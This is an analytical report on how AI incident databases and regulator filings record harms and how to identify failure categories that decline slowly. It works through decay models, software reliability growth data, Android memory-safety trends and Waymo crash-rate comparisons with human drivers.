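# Tracking slow-to-fix failures in incident data on deployed AI systems

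## What does incident data on deployed AI record, and what is a slow-to-fix failure?

Incident data on deployed AI records events in which an AI system in use played a part in causing harm. For example, a driverless taxi might knock down a cyclist, or a lawyer might file a brief full of court cases that a chatbot invented. Editors, regulators, news-monitoring software and the companies that run the systems all collect such events, though they do not collect the same ones. The practice comes from older industries. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work in late 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database with aviation in mind, because that industry archives its accidents to avoid repeating them.

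The obvious use of these records is to check whether AI is getting safer overall. Finding out which kinds of failure persist while others go away is harder. As engineers fix some failures quickly, a growing share of the remaining harm comes from the slow-to-fix ones. Identifying those in the records requires a few terms and a clear idea of who wrote the records.

### The basic terms

Suppose a company's driverless taxis drive 10 million miles in one city in their first year. They scrape parked cars 90 times, and 10 times they drive past a school bus that has stopped to let children off.

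An *incident* is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The scrapes are incidents. A bus passing in which nobody gets hurt is a near miss, and whether it also counts as an incident depends on the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database also admits near misses, but its test is stricter. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that flails until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. By that test, a taxi that passes the bus just as a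 crossing guard pulls a child back is a near miss, but a taxi that passes an empty pavement might not qualify. So even if everyone agrees on the facts, the ten passings could be ten cases or one, depending on the definition. This report counts all ten, which gives the company 100 incidents in its first year.

A *report* is a document about an event, such as a newspaper article or a court filing, and one incident can have many. A *failure category* is a group of incidents sorted by cause, behaviour or harm. "Passes a stopped school bus" is a category of behaviour, but someone else might file the same events under perception errors or danger to pedestrians, and the choice of scheme can change a trend. *Severity* is how bad the harm was or could have been. Passing a stopped school bus is more severe than a scrape that only damages the car, because it can kill a child.

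*Exposure* is, in the words of Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, "the opportunity for harm to occur". For taxis the usual measure is miles. A *rate* is incidents divided by exposure, and a *share* is one category's incidents as a fraction of all incidents. In the second year the fleet doubles its mileage and the engineers get much better at parked cars:

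| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 20 million | +100% |
| Parked cars scraped | 90 | 40 | −56% |
| School buses passed | 10 | 16 | +60% |
| All incidents | 100 | 56 | −44% |
| Scrapes per million miles | 9.0 | 2.0 | −78% |
| Buses passed per million miles | 1.0 | 0.8 | −20% |
| All incidents per million miles | 10.0 | 2.8 | −72% |
| Buses passed as a share of all incidents | 10% | 29% | nearly tripled |

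The number of buses passed went up, the rate went down, and the share nearly tripled. None of these figures contradicts the others.

Miles are a convenient measure of exposure but not always the right one, since a taxi can only pass a stopped bus if it meets one. If the fleet met 5,000 stopped buses in the first year and, after spreading into the suburbs, 16,000 in the second, it passed 2 in every thousand in the first year and 1 in every thousand in the second. The failure rate per stopped bus halved, while the rate per mile fell by a fifth.

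### Who enters a case, and what counts as one

**Databases built from news and submissions.** Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to include the event. Under Atherton and McGregor's criteria, they check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They accept allegations that have a public source, without ruling on whether the allegations are true.

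One case in this database is one event or one "traceable episode". A later article, lawsuit or regulator's inquiry about the same event goes into the existing entry as a further report. But an episode can be large. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which covers May to July 2026, lists one entry for more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and another for Waymo robotaxis that reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in two states. Mengesha and colleagues also found large entries when they used a language model to search the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Two entries matched for 2024, with one harm each, and twelve matched for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Most of those harms cannot have come from individual cases, because some of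 the twelve entries were composites built on general warnings or company statistics.

This is a particular problem for anyone looking for persistent failures, because they show up as repeated events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many as an unsolved question. If an editor treats sixteen bus passings as one episode, the second year adds one entry to the database, the same number that a year with three passings might add.

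By September 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached incident 1697 and report 7977. The number of live entries may be a little lower, since editors retire duplicates. Two years earlier, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) drew on just over 750 incidents. The standard reference for annual totals is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which takes its figures from this database. It lists 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Annual totals had stayed below 100 until 2022. Totals for past years also change, because editors keep adding older events.

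There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, only counts of entries added. Atherton (2026), in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026. The entry numbering implies 109 more for February to April, and 148 were added for May to July. At least 15 of those 148 concern manipulated media in Kosovo, where Atherton had deliberately searched older local press coverage. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research, so the increase should not be taken to show that more incidents occurred in those months.

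The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection that uses software instead of editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with a news service, which processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters them by event. Language models then sort the AI-related clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is anything that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, a much broader category than near misses. Each cluster counts as one case and stays open for four days, so later coverage will probably become a separate event. If a local paper reports that a taxi passed a school bus and the parents sue a month later, the AI Incident Database should have one incident with two reports, while the OECD may well have two events.

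In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The hazards from that month include a German official's forecast of 800,000 jobs lost to AI over fifteen years and Norway's restrictions on new data centres. Excluding hazards, Stanford HAI reports 435 incidents from the monitor in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025.

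The third large public collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. It takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires that the event become public and cause or potentially cause harm. The repository also collects controversies. The only figure found for its size is the "1,000+" entries in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, which is old and best treated as a minimum.

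**Mandatory reports to regulators.** Companies file these reports because a law requires it, and the law defines what counts as a case. Mengesha and colleagues rank vehicle crash filings among the few sources from which an analyst can identify the harm directly. But these filings leave out incidents without a crash, such as a taxi passing a school bus without touching anyone. For AI in general, the reporting duties are narrow. The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems and the most capable general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 covers a handful of frontier developers. Each sets its own threshold for how serious an incident must be. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other AI-specific reporting duty anywhere, apart from a New York law due to start in 2027. None of these laws requires anyone to publish the individual reports, so outsiders can't tell how many cases the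 regulators hold.

**Companies' own logs.** A company's internal records include user complaints, engineers' bug reports and alerts from automated monitors. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident records while avoiding the word "harm". Each ticket or alert is one case, so ten passengers' complaints about the same bus count as ten cases, and a passing that no person or monitor noticed isn't counted. Monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents in a set of generative AI cloud services.

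A major advantage of logs is that the company holding the complaints usually also knows how many miles its cars drove or how many conversations its chatbot held, which outsiders rarely know. But companies seldom share any of this information. McGregor attributes this to legal risk, since a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for a frank written account of what went wrong and why.

### What makes a category slow to fix

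With any of these sources, the number of recorded cases is the product of three quantities:

recorded cases = exposure × rate × inclusion probability

The *inclusion probability* is the chance that an event of a given kind enters the database, and it varies considerably between kinds of event. Mengesha and colleagues likewise write that raw counts conflate deployment, harm per exposure and the propensity to report. Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers not to present their database's counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Of the three factors Mengesha and colleagues list, only harm per exposure describes how the system behaves, so the definition of a slow-to-fix failure has to rest on it.

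A *slow-to-fix category* is a failure category whose rate per unit of exposure falls more slowly than the overall rate, or stays flat or rises while the overall rate falls. In the taxi example, the overall rate fell to 0.28 of its year 1 value in year 2. Buses passed are a slow-to-fix category because their rate fell only to 0.8 of its year 1 value. Scrapes are not, since their rate fell to 0.22.

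One can also express the speed as a *half-life*, the time in which a rate falls by half. If a rate goes from r₁ to r₂ over a time t and declines by a constant proportion, its half-life is t × ln 2 / ln(r₁/r₂). That comes to about three years for the buses and five and a half months for the scrapes. (Two years of data are a thin basis for either number.)

The definition is relative, so a category that halves every year is slow to fix if all the others fall by 90%. No category is slow to fix in a fleet where nothing improves, however dangerous the cars are. The definition also doesn't account for severity, so a slow-to-fix failure can be trivial, and someone still has to assess how much harm it does.

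People easily mistake a category's large share of incidents for a sign that it is slow to fix. Scrapes made up 71% of the second year's incidents, yet they fell faster than any other category. A share that grows from year to year is better evidence of slowness. If both rates use the same exposure and the records are complete, a category's share grows exactly when its rate falls more slowly than the total rate. Public databases are incomplete, so a category's share in them can also grow because journalists have become more interested in it.

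A defect is one specific fault, and its repair time, which runs from discovery to patch, is separate from how quickly a category of failures declines. Suppose a badly placed sensor causes most of the scrapes and the company needs fourteen months to redesign the mounting. The repair is slow, but the scrapes largely stop once it is done. With the buses, the engineers could patch every known case within a week and the category might still hardly shrink, because the taxis go on passing buses under new combinations of hedge, hill and low sun.

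A newly discovered failure has no trend yet. If the taxis first drive into floodwater in the second year, there is one rate and nothing to compare it with, and the failure may prove easy to fix. An incident that is new to the database may also have happened years earlier. Atherton's list for the summer of 2026, for example, includes an alleged wrongful arrest after a facial recognition lead, dated June 2021.

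For an engineer, a slow category is a sign that the current kind of fix is not working and that another patch of the same kind will probably fail too. An engineer who sets priorities by share of incidents would put the whole team on scrapes, where the current method is already working. A regulator deciding whether the company may double its fleet again will see that the overall rate has fallen by 72%, and could reasonably approve. But if the bus rate per mile falls by another fifth while the mileage doubles, the number of passed buses will rise from 16 to about 26 in the third year.

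The risk to a child getting off a bus depends on how many taxis meet the bus and how often one of them fails to stop. Parked cars don't affect that risk, and neither number can be read from the overall rate.

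## Why do slowly declining failures come to dominate what is left?

If the taxi company's two failure rates keep falling by the same proportions as in the second year, the third year will bring 0.44 scrapes and 0.64 passed school buses per million miles. Passed buses, a tenth of all incidents at the start, will then make up 59% of them, even though the engineers reduced their rate every year. Whenever failure rates keep falling by different proportions, the failure that declines most slowly eventually makes up most of what is left.

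### The decay model

Suppose an AI system fails in several ways, and the rate of each category falls by a constant proportion per year. At time t the total rate is

R(t) = Σ rᵢ e^(−kᵢt)

Here rᵢ is the starting rate of category i, and kᵢ is its decay constant, which measures how fast the rate falls. The half-life is ln 2 / kᵢ, so a larger constant means a shorter half-life.

In the long run, the slowest category's share of all incidents tends to one. Call that category C and divide its rate by the total:

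s_C(t) = 1 / (1 + Σ (rᵢ/r_C) e^(−(kᵢ − k_C)t))

The sum runs over all the other categories. They decline faster than C, so each kᵢ − k_C is positive, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, and C's share approaches one. C's starting rate affects only how long this takes. A category A that starts out more common than C drops below it after ln(r_A/r_C) / (k_A − k_C) years. Because of the logarithm, making C ten times rarer at the start adds only a fixed delay of ln(10) / (k_A − k_C) years.

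The model also predicts how fast the total falls. Let K be the proportional speed of that fall, −R′/R. Differentiating the sum gives

K(t) = Σ sᵢkᵢ

which is the mean of the decay constants, weighted by each category's current share sᵢ. The shares keep shifting. Each one changes at the rate sᵢ(K − kᵢ), which is negative for a category that declines faster than the average. Putting this into the derivative of K gives

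K′(t) = K² − Σ sᵢkᵢ² = −Var(k)

where the variance uses the same weights. A variance is never negative, so overall progress slows for as long as categories with different decay constants remain, even if no category's own decline slows at all.

The same mathematics applies to death rates. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows that the frail die first in a mixed population, so the observed death rate moves towards that of the most robust group. One of its examples is former prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate can fall even if no one reforms, because those most likely to reoffend may already have done so. In the decay model, easily fixed failures correspond to the frail, and K corresponds to the death rate.

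Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, proved the general form: "the change in the average equals the average change minus the variance". If each category's decay rate is constant, the average change is zero and only the variance remains. The result also covers rates that rise as engineers get better at their work. In Vaupel and Zhang's example, half of a group of childless women are married. The yearly rate of first births is 0.5 for the married and 0.1 for the unmarried, and both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. The variance is 0.04, so the rate for the whole group *falls* by 0.02 a year. Similarly, a company could speed up its repairs in every category and still see overall progress slow down. Vaupel and Yashin make this point about oil exploration, where geologists may become more skilled while each new discovery takes more drilling, because earlier geologists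 found the big, easy fields.

Reliability engineers have seen this effect too. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes Frank Proschan's study of air-conditioning failures on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. The failure rate looked constant on each plane but appeared to decline when he pooled the data.

### A worked example

Take a chatbot with three categories of failure. At launch, A causes 900 incidents per million uses, B causes 90 and C causes 10. Their half-lives are 6, 12 and 60 months. The rates per million uses then develop as follows:

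| Years since launch | A | B | C | Total | Fall in total over the year | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 225 | 45 | 8.7 | 279 | 72% | 3% |
| 2 | 56 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 86 | 69% | 9% |
| 3 | 14 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 32 | 63% | 21% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 15 | 53% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 42% | 58% |

After five years the total rate has fallen by 99%. C has only halved, and its share has gone from 1% to 58%. By year ten it would be 97%. (How much harm a C incident does is a separate matter, which calls for weighting by severity.)

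The half-life of the total rises from 6.3 months at launch to nearly 19 months after five years, although the half-lives of A, B and C do not change. The slowdown is hard to see early on. At launch A makes up 90% of incidents, so the variance is small, and the yearly fall only shrinks from 72% to 69%. Progress slows most sharply between the third and fourth years, when the three shares are closer to equal. An analyst who assumed after two years that the total would keep falling by 69% a year would predict 2.6 incidents per million uses at year five, less than a third of the actual figure.

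C overtakes A after 3.6 years. If C had started a tenth as common, at one incident per million uses, it would have overtaken A after about five and a half years. At launch, it would have accounted for about one in a thousand incidents, so nobody would have had much reason to look at it.

Suppose the chatbot also becomes popular, so that yearly use doubles from 1 million to 32 million. Multiplying each rate by that year's use gives the number of incidents:

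| Years since launch | Uses | A | B | C | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 million | 450 | 90 | 17 | 557 |
| 2 | 4 million | 225 | 90 | 30 | 345 |
| 3 | 8 million | 112 | 90 | 53 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 million | 56 | 90 | 92 | 238 |
| 5 | 32 million | 28 | 90 | 160 | 278 |

The number of C incidents grows sixteenfold while C's rate halves. The number of B incidents stays at 90 because B's rate halves in exactly the time that use doubles. The total falls for four years and then starts to rise, even though the chatbot becomes 42% safer per use in the year the rise begins.

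A category's count grows whenever use grows faster than the category's rate falls. If use grows at the proportional rate g, the count is proportional to e^((g − k)t), so it rises when g is greater than k, or equivalently when use doubles in less than the category's half-life. A company that doubles its users every year therefore needs a half-life of a year or less in every category to keep the number of people harmed from growing.

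### Rarely triggered faults

The model's assumptions are hard to check on AI systems, which have short records. Software engineers have collected failure data for much longer. The best-known set comes from Ed Adams, who published a study of problem reports on large IBM systems in 1984. Adams sorted the faults in nine products by how often each one would cause a failure if nobody removed it. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces a table of his results, which divides the faults into eight classes. A fault in the most active class causes a failure about every 19 months of running time, and a fault in the least active class about every 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. In every product, around a third of the faults belonged to the least active class, and about 1% or fewer to the most active.

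A small share of the faults, around 2% according to Hatton (2001) in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, therefore caused most of the failures Adams observed. The table supports this. In the first product, the two most active classes contain 1.9% of the faults and account for about 66% of the failure rate, while the least active class contains 34% of the faults and accounts for less than 1%.

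If programmers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, the faults that cause failures often disappear early. Littlewood describes how, as a program improves, its faults become harder to find and each one found matters less, two effects that reinforce each other. In the decay model, a fault with failure rate λ survives a running time t with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is λe^(−λt). The decay constant is the fault's own failure rate, so faults that rarely cause failures are slow to disappear.

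In the first IBM product, the rarest class of faults starts with 0.7% of the failure rate. If every repair works, its share rises to 6% after 1,000 months of running time, 25% after 10,000 and 93% after 100,000, when the total rate is roughly 750 times lower than at the start. Adams's table gives only the sizes of the faults, and the perfect repairs are an assumption.

Running time adds up across machines. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one computer will appear about every six months somewhere among 10,000 computers. Hatton notes that a larger share of the faults will cause failures in products that quickly build up many years of use. Wide use therefore helps engineers find rare faults, but after users have already run into them.

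In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield used the same assumptions to derive an upper limit on the expected failure rate. After a running time t, a fault with failure rate λ contributes λe^(−λt) on average, which is greatest when λ is 1/t. Faults with higher rates have probably gone by then, and those with lower rates still add little. This average is at most 1/(et) for any fault, where e is about 2.718, so a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et). With 100 faults and 1,000 months of use, that is at most one failure every 27 months. Lowering this limit tenfold takes ten times as much use. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with an experiment in which programs containing 31 distinct faults ran on random inputs, and most of the observed times between failures were longer than the limit required.

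### Growth curves for the total rate

Many engineers record only the total number of failures, without sorting them by cause. In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted the average time between failures against total test time on logarithmic axes and found that the points tended to fall on a straight line. Engineers have since seen this pattern in many industries, according to *Duane plots*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Such a line means that the failure rate is proportional to t^(−β), where t is total test time and β is the slope of the line. NIST gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the usual range for β. The low end describes an inexperienced team or a system with poorly understood failure mechanisms, and the high end is close to the best that engineers achieve.

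On a Duane curve, each halving of the failure rate takes longer than the last, because testers have to multiply the total test time so far by 2^(1/β), where β is the slope. That factor is about 3 at a slope of 0.6 and about 10 at a slope of 0.3. Littlewood's figures for a command and control system follow this pattern. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, which gives a slope of about 0.53.

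The decay model predicts this kind of slowdown, but a Duane curve can't continue forever if, as the model assumes, the number of faults is finite and repairs are perfect. Under those assumptions, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit falls in proportion to 1/t, so a curve with a slope below 1 must eventually cross it. Either the Duane pattern is temporary, or failures keep coming from sources the model leaves out, such as bad repairs or new faults.

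In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, the NASA engineer Jones doubts for a different reason that the decline continues indefinitely. Jones took 14 sets of failure times from the reliability literature, mostly from military handbooks. In four sets, the failure rate ended at two to five times its initial value. In the other ten, it fell quickly and then levelled off at between 2.4% and 53% of its initial value, averaging 17%. These percentages are shaky because Jones estimated the initial rate from the first failure alone. In the largest set, that failure came at time 0.7, and the improvement would have looked smaller if it had come later.

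A floor of this kind is consistent with the decay model. Category C in the chatbot example falls by only 13% in a year, too little to distinguish from a constant in a short test with few failures. For planning next year's work, the difference between a category that never declines and one that halves every five years may matter little.

### A stubborn category that shrank

A category of failure that has been declining slowly can start to decline faster. Memory-safety bugs let a program read or write memory it should not touch, such as the space just past the end of a list, and attackers can use them to take control of a device. In 2019 these bugs made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google (2024) describes the level before the decline as a "stubbornly high plateau".

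Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives a projection of 36 for 2024, when they made up 24% of all Android vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (November 2025) reported that this share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The drop from 223 to the projected 36 in five years corresponds to a half-life of just under two years.

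Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory-safety errors, while leaving much of the old code in place. In a statement quoted by Arghire, Google explains that "once we turn off the tap of new vulnerabilities, they decrease exponentially". TechRadar's *Google hails move to Rust for huge drop in memory vulnerabilities* describes a simulation in which vulnerabilities fell sharply over five years even though the amount of memory-unsafe code grew slightly. Most vulnerabilities are in new code, and older code becomes safer as developers review and repair it.

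One extra term adds this to the decay model. If new releases add failures to a category at a rate a, while repairs remove a proportion k of what is there, the category's rate changes by

r′ = a − kr

and settles at a/k. A plateau can therefore persist while engineers repair bugs as fast as ever. Patching faster lowers the plateau, whereas stopping the inflow removes it and leaves an exponential decline.

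The Android figures are good evidence that a large, long-standing category can shrink quickly. However, they are counts of discovered vulnerabilities, so they depend on how hard people looked, and they aren't adjusted for exposure. If the counts and percentages refer to the same totals, all other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, which explains part of the fall in the category's share. It doesn't explain the large fall in the category's own count.

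Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on one bug in about 5 million lines, and the developers caught that bug before release. Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its faults. But even if Rust's true density were a hundred times higher, it would still be far below that of C and C++.

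### What makes a category slow

To remove a failure, engineers have to encounter it, find its cause, and make a practical change that keeps working. Difficulty at any of these steps can make a category of failures decline slowly.

Rare triggers delay the first step, because the engineers can't learn from a particular combination of hedge, hill and low sun until a taxi encounters a school bus under those conditions. If a category consists of thousands of such combinations, each is so rare that fixing it doesn't lower the overall rate much.

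Finding the cause of a failure can take far longer than repairing it. Hatton uses the term "diagnostic distance" for the number of changes in a system's state between a fault acting and someone noticing the failure. In one case, two computers gave slightly different results from the same signal-processing package. Hatton and a colleague spent about three months, on and off, tracing the difference to one line among more than 70,000. If each fault must cause d failures before anyone identifies it, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the remaining failure rate becomes d times as high. A chatbot's behaviour comes from a vast set of learned numbers, so its failures may not trace back to a single faulty line.

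Engineers also need a way to tell whether a fix worked. A scraped car is easy to spot, so a team can compare two versions of the software by counting scrapes. It is harder to tell whether a chatbot's reply gave a distressed person too much encouragement, because two reviewers may disagree about the same conversation, and the harm may appear weeks later or not at all. Without an agreed test, a team can't tell which of two changes is better, and may keep the one that only looks better to its reviewers.

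Other failures have a known remedy with unacceptable side effects. A taxi that stopped for every large yellow vehicle would pass very few school buses, but it would also stop for delivery vans and block the road. A chatbot that refused all medical questions would give no dangerous medical advice, but it would also withhold useful advice. The company has to trade one kind of error against the other, and the failure rate stays near the level it chooses until someone finds a method that reduces both. According to Vander Stoep, earlier defences against memory bugs slowed software considerably and took up a lot of developers' time. With Rust, developers spent about 25% less time on code review, and they had to withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often. That probably made it much easier for Google to keep up the effort for years.

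A repair may also lose its effect because people respond to it. In their model, Bishop and Bloomfield define a fault's failure rate as the probability that users supply an input that triggers it, and they assume that the pattern of inputs is stable. Attackers deliberately change that pattern. If a company blocks one wording that makes its chatbot produce dangerous instructions, attackers try other wordings and share those that work. Inputs that almost nobody would have typed by chance become common, and the failure rate can rise even though the system hasn't changed. The taxis don't have this problem with school buses, because bus drivers have no reason to look for places where the taxis fail to stop.

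Ordinary users can cancel out an improvement without meaning to. When a chatbot invents a court case, the false citation reaches a judge only if the lawyer doesn't check it. The rate of harm is roughly the rate of inventions multiplied by the fraction that lawyers don't check. If the chatbot invents cases half as often, but lawyers trust it more and leave 40% of the inventions unchecked instead of 20%, the same number of false citations per brief reaches a judge. The developer controls only how often the chatbot invents cases, and reducing that may lead lawyers to check less.

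These difficulties often occur together. For example, a hostile user may deliberately look for rare triggers, and the company may reject the obvious fix because it would block too many harmless requests. A category of failure with several of these difficulties will probably decline slowly, but only measuring its rate can confirm this.

### Where the model fails

The decay model assumes that each category declines steadily from a fixed starting point, but companies keep changing their systems. Suppose releases add 14 incidents per million uses per year to category A, which has a half-life of six months. A then settles at about 10 incidents per million uses, twice C's rate after five years. It would dominate the remaining failures even though engineers repair it ten times as fast as C. Repairs can also add failures. Hatton cites evidence that one in seven corrections is faulty, which is one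 reason to measure the effectiveness of fixes separately. Littlewood leaves open whether failure rates in practice approach zero or level off where new faults balance the removed ones.

Changes in use have a similar effect. When people start using a program in a new way, they reach faults that earlier users never triggered, and Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to jump each time this happens. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) follows a large operating system for two years after its release and reports that the mix of conditions triggering its failures changed. A taxi company that expands from city centres to suburbs should expect the same, even if it never alters the software.

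The exponential form is also only an approximation, because a single category in the records, such as "passes a stopped school bus", covers many causes with different half-lives. The decline within a category therefore slows for the same reason the overall decline does. Engineers fix the common situations first, the rare ones remain, and the category's half-life grows. A half-life estimated from the first year or two will usually be too short, and a forecast based on it will predict too few failures.

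Finer categories would help, but the records often lack the detail to support them. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) analyses a large set of hard-drive records that list each failure but never its mechanism. An analyst can fit several mechanisms to such data without being able to confirm any of them. A flat incident rate for an AI system is just as ambiguous. It may mean that repairs don't work, or that they work but each release brings new failures of the same kind. Engineers need a different repair if the repairs don't work, but need to change how they build new versions if each release brings new failures. To tell which, they have to know which version of the system produced each incident and whether the previous version had the same fault.

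## Which failures of deployed AI have been slow to fix?

To show that a category of failure is slow to fix, an analyst needs its rate on at least two dates, the overall failure rate on the same dates, and a measure of exposure that doesn't change between them. Hardly any public data on deployed AI meet that standard. People who say a failure is slow to fix usually cite other evidence, such as a comparison with human drivers or a growing list of cases. That evidence can help narrow the search for slow-to-fix failures, but it doesn't establish a trend.

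### Driverless cars

Waymo publishes how many miles its taxis drive without a human driver. Other operators release few mileage figures or none, so Waymo is the only one whose crash rates outsiders can calculate with any confidence.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares 56.7 million of these miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same places and on the same types of road. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires, and the human rates from police records. It sorts crashes into 11 groups: crashes with pedestrians; with cyclists; with motorcycles; single-vehicle crashes; secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision; five types of two-vehicle collision (at an intersection, front to rear, sideways, head-on and while backing); and all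 other crashes.

The largest reduction was in collisions at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Waymo also had significantly lower rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, and of single-vehicle and secondary crashes. Its rate was not significantly higher for any type of crash.

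That list of reductions omits five groups: front-to-rear, sideways, head-on and backing crashes, and the remainder. Either Waymo's cars were no better than people at avoiding these crashes, or too few of them happened in 56.7 million miles to tell. Waymo's latest update covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and helps distinguish these explanations. The table gives its figures for injury crashes. The intervals are exact Poisson limits on Waymo's count and treat the human benchmark as known.

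| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% | 56–97% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
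| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Sideways crashes and those in the remaining category are now clearly below the human level, so their absence from the earlier list did not indicate a slow-to-fix failure. Head-on and backing crashes are still too rare to judge. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, and chance could easily produce that difference.

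Front-to-rear crashes are harder to interpret. If Waymo's rate had been 48% below the benchmark from the start, the earlier study would have contained about 18 of these crashes, compared with 35 for human drivers. A study of that size should detect such a difference about seven times in eight. The earlier study may have missed it by chance, or Waymo's cars may have got better at avoiding these crashes after January 2025, which would count against calling them slow to fix. But the update also adds Atlanta, and the benchmark may have changed in other ways, so this is only a hint of improvement.

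Waymo's mix of injury crashes is very different from that of human drivers. People driving the same distance would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, 17% of them front to rear. Waymo had about 182, 48% of them front to rear. Front-to-rear crashes had the smallest proportional reduction and became the largest group, as in the decay model. But the decay model follows one system over time, while these figures compare two kinds of driver, so they don't show how quickly each type of crash is declining. A type that Waymo has 48% less often than people could be halving every year, and one that it has 96% less often might not have changed since the service began.

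Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road safety research body, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines*. Human drivers don't report many of their small crashes, whereas NHTSA at the time required operators to report almost any contact. To account for this, the researchers read the operators' description of every crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, leaving aside the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did.

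Of 977 separate incidents, 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Teoh and colleagues judged 159 of these, or 22%, to be reportable or possibly reportable. The judgement is subjective but consistent with police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest.

Only 64 of the 159 crashes involved a Waymo without a human driver. Driverless Waymos traveled about 50 million miles, so they were in 1.28 crashes per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, or 4% according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but Waymo had only two crashes there.

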